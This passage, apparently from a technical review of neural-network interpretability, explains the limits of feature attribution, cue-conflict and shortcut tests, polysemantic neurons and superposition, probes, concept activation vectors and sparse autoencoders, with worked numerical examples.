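The methods can also give different results for the same network. For min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Averaging over the orders in which the inputs can be changed gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs equally, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) cites counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and offers four sets of axioms to replace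 them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Integrated gradients was also designed to give identical scores for any two networks that compute the same function, however different they are inside. This is reasonable for explaining a prediction, but it limits what the scores can reveal about a network's features. Suppose one Othello network stores each disc as black or white, another stores it as mine or yours, and both make the same predictions in every game. Their attributions would be identical, so they couldn't show which network uses which features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the general problem underspecification, meaning that several explanations fit the same inputs and outputs equally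 well.

### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps depend at all on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until these had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. Both tests assume that a map cannot describe what a network learned if it looks the same when the network has learned something else, or nothing.

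Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, failed because its maps barely changed however many layers were random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The plain gradient and GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the last convolutional layer, both passed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were random, but the signs of the scores were scrambled.

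Sundararajan and Taly (2018), designers of integrated gradients, had already replied to an earlier version of this work. They traced the maps' apparent insensitivity to how that version compared them. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, like the baseline, so they score zero in every network. If the comparison also ignores the signs of the scores, those shared zeros make any two maps look similar. The correlation between the maps of the trained and randomised networks fell to zero when the signs were kept. It fell to about 0.4 when the signs were ignored but the black pixels were left out, the same as for two random vectors multiplied by the same image. Sundararajan and Taly cautioned that this does not show attribution to be trustworthy.

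Another objection is that the choice of task can make a correct map look like a random network's map. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so an untrained network's map may highlight it too. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a rectangle, and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object, and its map differed clearly from a random network's.

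Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of independent random noise also gets an excellent score on these tests, because two such maps have nothing in common. They found that guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients at predicting which regions would most affect the output when blurred. If the lower layers do not respond to part of an image, changing the upper layers cannot make that part relevant, so a good map should stay partly the same after such a change.

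The randomisation tests can therefore rule out a method for a particular network and task, provided that a correct map would have to change under the randomisation. They cannot rank the methods that pass, and passing is weak evidence that a method's maps are correct.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) starts from what a user might want to know. Suppose a model scores loan applications and an applicant's income has a positive attribution. Would a higher income improve the score?

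An input's attribution does not necessarily show how a small change in that input would affect the output. In a model with a single input x, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline, whatever the function does between the two points or just beyond x. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the functions f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x² both rise from 0 to 1, so both give an attribution of 1. But their slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −1, so if x is income, a little more of it would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

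The theorem extends this to models with many inputs and to every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. Then for any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, there are two models, one with each behaviour, that have the same attribution for the input in question. In the worst case, a test based on the attribution can do no better than guessing, because its probability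 of detecting a behaviour that is present and its probability of correctly ruling out one that is absent add up to at most 1.

Attributions might work much better on trained networks than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because the researchers scored single pixels, and people rarely need to know the effect of one pixel.

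Defenders of attribution mostly accept the theorem but dispute its consequences. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method rests on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, and that its scores are meaningful relative to those assumptions. They propose a checklist for reporting these assumptions. But a user who knows which baseline produced a score may still not know whether more income would help.

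*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful defence. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are informative about functions with small gradients and low curvature, but not about arbitrary differentiable functions. SHAP is similarly informative about shallow decision trees. Someone who relies on an attribution therefore needs separate evidence that the model is simple in the relevant sense, which is hard to get for a large network.

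One could also give up the axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the usual axioms are too restrictive, and they keep linearity but drop completeness. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores a model's internal components, is neither complete nor linear. The theorem doesn't apply to such methods, but they could still be unreliable.

Some criticism of attribution confuses what a model uses with what predicts the target. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone. A model can recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that popular methods give weight to variables like x₂, which have no statistical association with the target. This objection matters to a doctor looking for causes of a disease. But the weight on x₂ describes the model correctly, because changing x₂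 changes the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering the user's question more directly, by brute force, changing the input many times and recording the output. For example, suppose we want to know whether ten pixels containing a watermark affect the diagnosis from an X-ray. If we know a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 evaluations will detect a dependence of a specified size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

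### Inputs on which two variables conflict

Equally accurate models can also use correlated inputs differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when two correlated inputs have equal effects on the target, any model that favours one has a counterpart with the same loss that favours the other. If two variables always have the same value in the training data, a model that uses only one can give the same outputs as a model that uses only the other, both on that data and on any test set from the same source, so we can't tell from a model's accuracy which variable it uses.

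We can distinguish a model that uses the subject from one that uses the nearest noun by testing inputs on which the two conflict. In "The key is here", the subject is also the nearest noun, so both models choose the correct verb. After "The key to the cabinets", they choose different verbs, because the subject is singular and the nearest noun is plural. A similar confound, between profession and gender, affects classifiers that read short biographies.

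The best-known experiment of this kind used shape and texture, which nearly always agree in photographs. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 chose the texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), whereas people mostly go by shape. The usual measure is

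shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture)),

where N(shape) and N(texture) are the numbers of images that the model assigns to the shape's class and the texture's class. Images that it assigns to some third class don't count. A network that gave the shape's class on 30 images out of 1,000, the texture's class on 10 and something else on the other 960 would have a shape bias of 0.75, though it recognised very little.

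Later work found that the images are confounded. In the original images, the texture covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the background texture raised the shape bias of ordinary networks as much as training on stylised images had raised it on the original test. A network's score therefore depends partly on how much texture the image contains. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that in other images the supposed texture carries traces of the outline of the object it came from, so a network that chooses the "texture" class may be responding to shape.

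*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reported that standard vision encoders still classified mostly by texture on a conflict test made from small images, while encoders trained with guidance from language relied markedly more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reported a similar change with a training regime modelled on how human vision develops. Texture bias therefore depends on how a network is trained. These results may not hold for the large multimodal models now in use, which learn from very different data.

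### Predictive features and available features

A network may learn texture even when shape works as well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2023) studies shortcuts, which are features that a network relies on in place of the ones its designers intended. A feature here is a latent variable of the data. The paper distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how well it predicts the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. Hermann and colleagues generated data in which they could vary the two separately.

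Suppose a network classifies images of two kinds of animal. Shape indicates the correct class in 90% of images and the background does so in 80%, and their errors are independent. Only shape is correct in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of images, and only the background is correct in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. When they disagree, shape is therefore correct about 69% of the time, and an ideal classifier would follow it. If the network follows the background instead, predictivity cannot explain its choice.

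Hermann and colleagues found that networks sometimes rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. Their theory implies that some bias towards shortcuts is inevitable in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, but not in a linear network. On natural images, standard vision models also relied on features other than the intended one more than the statistics of the data would justify. It is therefore risky to infer which variable a model uses from how well each predicts the label. Measuring availability helps, but outside synthetic data, availability is hard to separate from predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation to the true label.

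### Variables nobody varied

A conflict test compares only the variables its designers chose, so a network with a high shape bias may still depend on colour, camera angle or background. *Shortcut Features* gives an example from Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds. The researchers defined one shortcut that the network learned faster than the true label and another that it learned more slowly. The availability measure detected the fast one but could not detect a shortcut learned later than another. The larger number of land birds in the data had also become a shortcut.

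With a list of 20 candidate variables, we could test all 190 pairs and, with more effort, many of the larger combinations. But we can't test a variable that isn't on the list. Once a radiologist has noticed that some X-rays carry a hospital's watermark, we can easily remove the mark and see whether the diagnosis changes. If nobody has noticed, the model can pass every other test while still relying on the watermark. Random changes to the input won't reliably reveal such a variable, because a variable spread over thousands of pixels may stay the same when we alter a few of them, and the number of evaluations needed to cover all joint changes grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

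## Why did researchers doubt that one neuron stands for one concept?

If each neuron in a model stood for one concept, we could list the model's variables by examining its neurons one at a time, including variables nobody had thought to test. A diagnostic network that relied on a hospital's watermark would have a watermark neuron, and somebody would eventually find it. Between 2020 and 2023, several studies persuaded most interpretability researchers that reading neurons this way wouldn't work, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated.

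### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron appears in *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), an essay that mostly defends the study of single neurons. The researchers studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each neuron, they collected the photographs that activated it most strongly and generated images by adjusting pixels to raise its activation. Everything in a generated image is there because it makes the neuron fire, whereas a photograph also contains things that happened to be in the scene.

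Many neurons had a clear meaning under these tests. The researchers could even largely reproduce the behaviour of the trained curve-detecting neurons by setting the weights by hand. But neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The generated images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron was not detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share.

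Neurons with several meanings make a network's connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and we can't examine them separately.

Olah and colleagues also found a possible reason for the mixing in InceptionV1. In a middle layer, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector, and the car signal goes to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network thus separates cars from dogs before mixing them. They inferred that mixing saves neurons, since later layers can still tell the two apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. They called this superposition. Cammarata, one of those colleagues, has since changed his mind and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation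 for InceptionV1.

### Meanings that change with the dataset

Researchers usually interpreted a unit of a language model by reading the sentences that activated it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this with four collections of text totalling about 625,000 sentences. The top sentences for unit 221 from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. Those from novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

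To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set was top-activating or random. Both found one for 20 of 25 units but only 4 of 29 random sets. They also both found one for 27 of 33 random directions in the same space. So the patterns were real properties of the sentences, but they gave no reason to prefer the units to any other direction. Across the four collections, a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average.

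Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences on similar subjects cluster together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to come from one cluster and resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the most extreme cluster differs between collections. Some of the apparent meaning came from the annotators, some of whom reported almost three times as many patterns per direction as others.

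These units are coordinates of the output vector of BERT's last layer, not MLP neurons. They don't form a privileged basis, so it's unsurprising that they did no better than random directions. The study is strong evidence against interpreting any unit from its top examples in one dataset, but weaker evidence against the idea that each MLP neuron stands for one concept. It also found some consistent meaning that wasn't visible in the top examples. For some pairings of a unit with a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent across the unit's whole activation range, and did so in all four datasets. This was true of 1.9% of pairings, far more than expected by chance.

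### Word pairs and French text in Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied MLP neurons in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They looked for neurons that detect more than 100 properties of text, using probes that could draw on at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best predicts the property. If one neuron predicts it poorly but several together predict it well, the model may represent the property across several neurons.

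One set of properties was 21 compound words, such as "prime factors" and "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For each compound, the researchers found many early-layer neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from other word pairs containing one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model responds to "prime factors", but 16 of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens of text were on a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe".

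The model could still identify a compound by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to many other things, but the other things differed from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" from nearly everything else. Combining neurons this way lets a layer represent more word pairs than it has neurons. For example, nine neurons can represent 12 word pairs if each pair is assigned three neurons and no two pairs share more than one. Each neuron then responds to four pairs. When one pair occurs, all three of its neurons are active, while any other pair has at most one of its neurons active. With 999 neurons, the same scheme can represent 166,167 pairs.

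The scheme depends on word pairs being mutually exclusive, since only one pair can end at a given token. If three pairs could occur together, they might activate all three neurons of a fourth pair that wasn't there.

In the middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to respond to a single context, such as French text, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One fired on the word "return" in Go but not in other languages that use the same keyword. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed it on other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some contexts get their own neurons because contexts matter a great deal and can overlap, which makes interference harmful.

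The researchers avoided claiming that these neurons have exactly one meaning, since any sample of text could miss a rare second meaning. A neuron can also seem to have a second meaning because the researcher's label is too narrow. For example, one neuron predicted titles of scientific papers very well, but such titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings.

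### Descriptions and ratings

Reading examples by hand is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4. For each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 wrote a short description from text that activated the neuron, then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone. Just over 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more, where 1 means the predictions matched the activations perfectly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this poor fit among the findings that turned the field away from neurons. The evidence is ambiguous, because a description may fail when the neuron has no simple meaning, when the describing model misses the meaning, or when the meaning doesn't fit in one sentence.

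*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used human judgement on a much smaller model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the neurons' activations to learn a set of features, and one team member rated neurons and features on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. The study had only one rater, and the model had only 512 neurons to cover everything from Korean text to web requests, so this may be close to the worst case for neurons.

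*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces doubts that one neuron stands for one concept back to 2013. It also cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues that found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron in a language model. The newer development was a theory that predicted polysemantic neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has three features to store but only two numbers to store them in. It gives each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

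w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Let x list how strongly each feature is present, and let W be the matrix with these directions as its columns. The network stores the point Wx. To recover the features, it projects this point onto each direction and sets negative values to zero with ReLU, so the reconstruction is ReLU(WᵀWx). WᵀW contains the dot products between the directions. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, with each of the other two.

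| Features present, x | Stored point, Wx | Projections, WᵀWx | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network reconstructs a single active feature exactly, because that feature's interference with the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. If two features are active, it reconstructs each at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel and the output is zero.

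The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and we count the squared error of the reconstruction. Dropping the third feature costs 1 whenever it is present, which is p on average. The triangle costs 0.5 when exactly two features are present and 3 when all three are, so on average it costs

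0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3 × p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

At p = 0.5 the triangle's error is 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.5 from dropping a feature. At p = 0.01 it is 0.00015, about 66 times smaller than the 0.01 from dropping a feature. The triangle has the lower error whenever p is below about 0.46, or below one third if the network can output the dropped feature's average value instead of zero. Sparsity helps because the errors occur only when features are active together, which seldom happens when each feature is rare.

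In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) let small networks of this kind learn their own directions. The networks stored more features than the vector had dimensions. The transition to doing so was abrupt, and the researchers compare it to a phase change in physics. The directions formed regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons, and some pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. The networks could also perform some kinds of computation on features stored this way. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far any of this applies to real networks.

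Superposition causes less interference in larger spaces. Only 4,096 directions can be exactly orthogonal in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, but the cosine between two random directions there is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude, compared with −0.5 in the triangle. If 100 other features are active at full strength in random directions, their combined interference with a given feature is typically about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16.

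### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, but researchers have often treated the two as the same thing. We observe polysemanticity in a single neuron, whereas superposition is the claim that a whole layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If a layer has more features than neurons and each feature activates at least one neuron, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of a two-neuron layer, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as dimensions.

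Bricken and colleagues describe a model in which training favours a neuron with two meanings, even though the model has no room for superposition. It has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Its data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and must otherwise guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

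When researchers trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, superposition disappeared, but the neurons still had no clear meanings. The researchers concluded that no such change to the architecture would make every neuron in a language model stand for one concept, and they turned to learned features instead.

We therefore can't measure how much superposition a model has by counting its polysemantic neurons. Finding that a model uses several neurons for one property isn't conclusive evidence of superposition either. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays soccer". A probe for that property would need all three neurons, even if each had only one meaning.

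### Does the argument apply to MLP neurons?

The triangle stores its features in a vector of two numbers, which the network computes as weighted sums with no nonlinearity. In a transformer, the residual stream fits this description much better than the MLP neurons do. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers compress features in roughly this way in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare neurons doesn't need to compress anything.

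The most important of Linsefors's four reasons is that superposition in both places would create too much interference. One experiment supports this indirectly. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that a toy model relied on an unintended mixing of its inputs in the training targets. The model had appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, which would be a clear example of neurons computing in superposition, but its advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

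The compound words in Pythia are evidence against this, because their overlapping codes were in MLP neurons of real language models. But noise matters least for compound words, since word pairs are mutually exclusive. Linsefors's argument from noise is therefore more convincing for concepts that often occur together, which is consistent with the neurons that appear to be dedicated to French and Go.

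Another reason is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Llama 3.1 8B has 112 MLP neurons for every dimension of its stream, so their output vectors cannot all be orthogonal. But this only shows that the stream needs compression. The neurons may need it too, because a single layer could have more useful things to compute than its 14,336 neurons, and common word pairs alone would probably exceed that number.

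A model might remove the noise with error correction, but Linsefors thinks this would probably take more neurons than superposition saves. In the scheme with nine neurons and 12 word pairs, we could clean up the signal by adding one neuron per pair that fires only when all three of its inputs are active, but this would add 12 neurons to a scheme that saves three. The model could also leave the noise in and rely on the correct answer getting the highest score, so superposition may still be possible even if error correction takes too many neurons.

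The last reason comes from Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters*, which describes a method for splitting a model's weights into simple parts. Only a small fraction of these parts should be needed to explain the model's behaviour on any one input. According to Linsefors, the method finds fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, whereas a layer that computed in superposition should have more. This is the most direct evidence of the four, but it depends on the method finding nearly all the parts and not merging separate ones. Rarely used parts would be the easiest to miss, and superposition works best for rare features.

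Factual knowledge is an obvious difficulty for Linsefors, who devotes a section to how a model without superposition could store more facts than it has neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to construct, without training, an MLP that stores F facts using a number of weights proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. Earlier experiments had found that trained language models come near this rate. If the constant of proportionality were 1, storing a million facts would take F log₂ F, or about 20 million, weights. A gated neuron in Llama has 12,288 weights, so about 1,600 neurons would be enough, or more than 600 facts per neuron.

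Facts stored this efficiently must share neurons. Whether that is superposition depends on whether each fact counts as a feature. A neuron could help recall hundreds of facts about French cities and still have one meaning, but one that helped recall hundreds of unrelated facts would be as hard to interpret as 4e:55. We can't infer from the storage rate which kind of neuron a trained model has.

### Interference weights

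Even if every neuron is easy to interpret, crowding in the residual stream makes the connections between neurons hard to interpret, because neurons in one layer affect those in later layers through the stream. The direct influence of one unit on another, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the vector the first writes and the vector the second reads. If these vectors overlap only because the stream is crowded, the virtual weight is nonzero even though the connection has no use.

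Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and a 256-dimensional residual stream. To spell ACETYLCHOLINE, the model must predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. The example doesn't depend on how neurons are interpreted, because it concerns the direct path from an input token to an output token.

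The researchers expanded the whole model into about 331 million virtual weights, replacing the MLP neurons with 4,096 learned features. They then measured the weights' effectiveness (how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities) and helpfulness (how much the loss rises when they remove it). The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, but it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths through the model outweigh it. When they ranked the weights by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top places and "E" rose to second, behind "T".

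Some large virtual weights make sense. One learned feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the first bytes of Chinese characters, as they should. But size alone was a poor guide to which connections mattered. Effectiveness was a better guide, and removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the model's loss was about 3.3). The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while the middle of the range was a mix of helpful and harmful ones.

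Even with the interference removed, the model was still too large for anyone to read. In a random sample of virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which would mean well over 100 million helpful weights in the full set, compared with 2.9 million weights in the original transformer. An estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about eight million connections for a one-layer model. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a better way of ranking the weights would not help much, and that progress depends on finding better units to connect.

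## How are concepts found inside a model?

A network's structure defines its neurons, but we have to search for other units. If we have a concept in mind, such as "the subject is plural", we can collect examples with and without it and look for a direction in the activations that separates them. Otherwise, we can use an algorithm to break the activations into parts and try to name the parts afterwards.

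### Subtracting averages

Suppose we want a direction for French text. We run the model on French and other texts, record the activations at one layer, average each group, and subtract the other texts' average from the French average. The result, called a difference of means, is a vector. We can project activations onto it to read the concept, or use it to steer the model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (July 2026) made vectors for many concepts this way. They recorded the residual stream just before Claude replied to a request to talk about each concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts.

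The method assumes that a concept adds roughly the same vector wherever it occurs, and that all other differences between the groups average out. The second assumption often fails. If 90% of the French texts are formal but only 50% of the others are, the result is the French direction plus 0.4 times the formality direction. Matching the two groups for formality would remove the extra term, but adding more texts from the same sources would not.

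### Probes and random labels

A linear probe uses the same labelled examples but learns the weighted sum of the activations that best predicts the label. Its weights can point in a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose again that x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone. The signal changes only x₁, so the difference of means, which shows how the concept changes the activations, points along (1, 0). The probe predicts the label better with (1, −1), because subtracting x₂ from x₁ cancels the noise.

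A probe's accuracy may also come from what the probe learned rather than from anything the model encodes. If the activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any labelling of it, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, the same one wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have encoded these arbitrary labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call predicting these random tags a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

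| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gains a tenth of a point on the real tags, which its greater capacity to memorise could easily explain. In finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version of the task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

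Judging probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer of a model seems to encode a property best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because it can identify the word more easily there.

Control tasks detect memorisation by a probe, but a probe can also compute something that the model does not. In Othello-GPT, the probes with a hidden layer recovered black and white by multiplying "mine" by the turn, which involves no memorisation of words. Even a selective probe does not show that the model uses the concept, because showing that requires an experiment on the model itself.

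### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a linear probe with the gradient of the output. Suppose we want to know whether an image classifier's score for "zebra" depends on stripes. We collect striped pictures (some of their experiments used only 30, from a search engine) and random pictures, and train a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For a zebra photograph with activations a and zebra score h(a), the sensitivity to stripes is

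S = ∇h(a)·v,

which is how fast the score rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

For example, suppose the layer has two units, h = a₁a₂, and v = (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of h is (a₂, a₁), so S = 0.6a₂ + 0.8a₁.

| Photograph | Activations | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
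| 2 | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−2, 1) | −1.0 |

S is positive for three of the four photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.75. *α-TCAV* (2026) interprets scores near 1 as a mostly positive influence, scores near 0 as a mostly negative one, and scores near 0.5 as neutral. The score depends only on the sign of S, so it would still be 0.75 if the three positive values were all 0.001, even though stripes would hardly matter.

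A TCAV score of 1 isn't strong evidence by itself either. If h were linear, say 2a₁ + a₂, its gradient would be (2, 1) for every photograph, so S would always be 2 and the score would be 1. But almost any random vector would also score exactly 0 or 1, because S would have the same sign for every photograph. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, and accept the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

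The vector captures whatever the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. This result is reassuring about the vector, but it also suggests that a classifier could appear sensitive to CEOs when it is only sensitive to suits. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a general weakness of this kind, in which a concept's score includes the contribution of any concept correlated with it. Small changes to the examples can also change scores substantially, and adjacent layers of the same network often give inconsistent results. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a vector may depend on where in the image the concept appears. For closely related concepts, such as black hair and brown hair, Kim and colleagues suggest training the classifier on one against the other so that the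 vector leaves out what they have in common.

These methods find only what someone thought to label, so they would miss the hospital's watermark unless somebody already suspected it. Even a good guess can be slightly off, as labeling the pieces black and white was for Othello-GPT.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer transformer. For each vector x, an encoder computes how strongly each of 4,096 features is present, and a decoder rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions:

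fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here eᵢ is the direction that the encoder reads for feature i, dᵢ is the unit-length direction that the decoder writes, and b and cᵢ are constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features at once. Without the penalty, the decomposition would be arbitrary, because the same vector can be written in infinitely many ways when the dictionary has more elements than dimensions. For example, the three directions of the triangle in the previous section add up to zero, so the point (1, 0) equals both w₁ and 2w₁ + w₂ + w₃. Both reconstructions have zero error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first.

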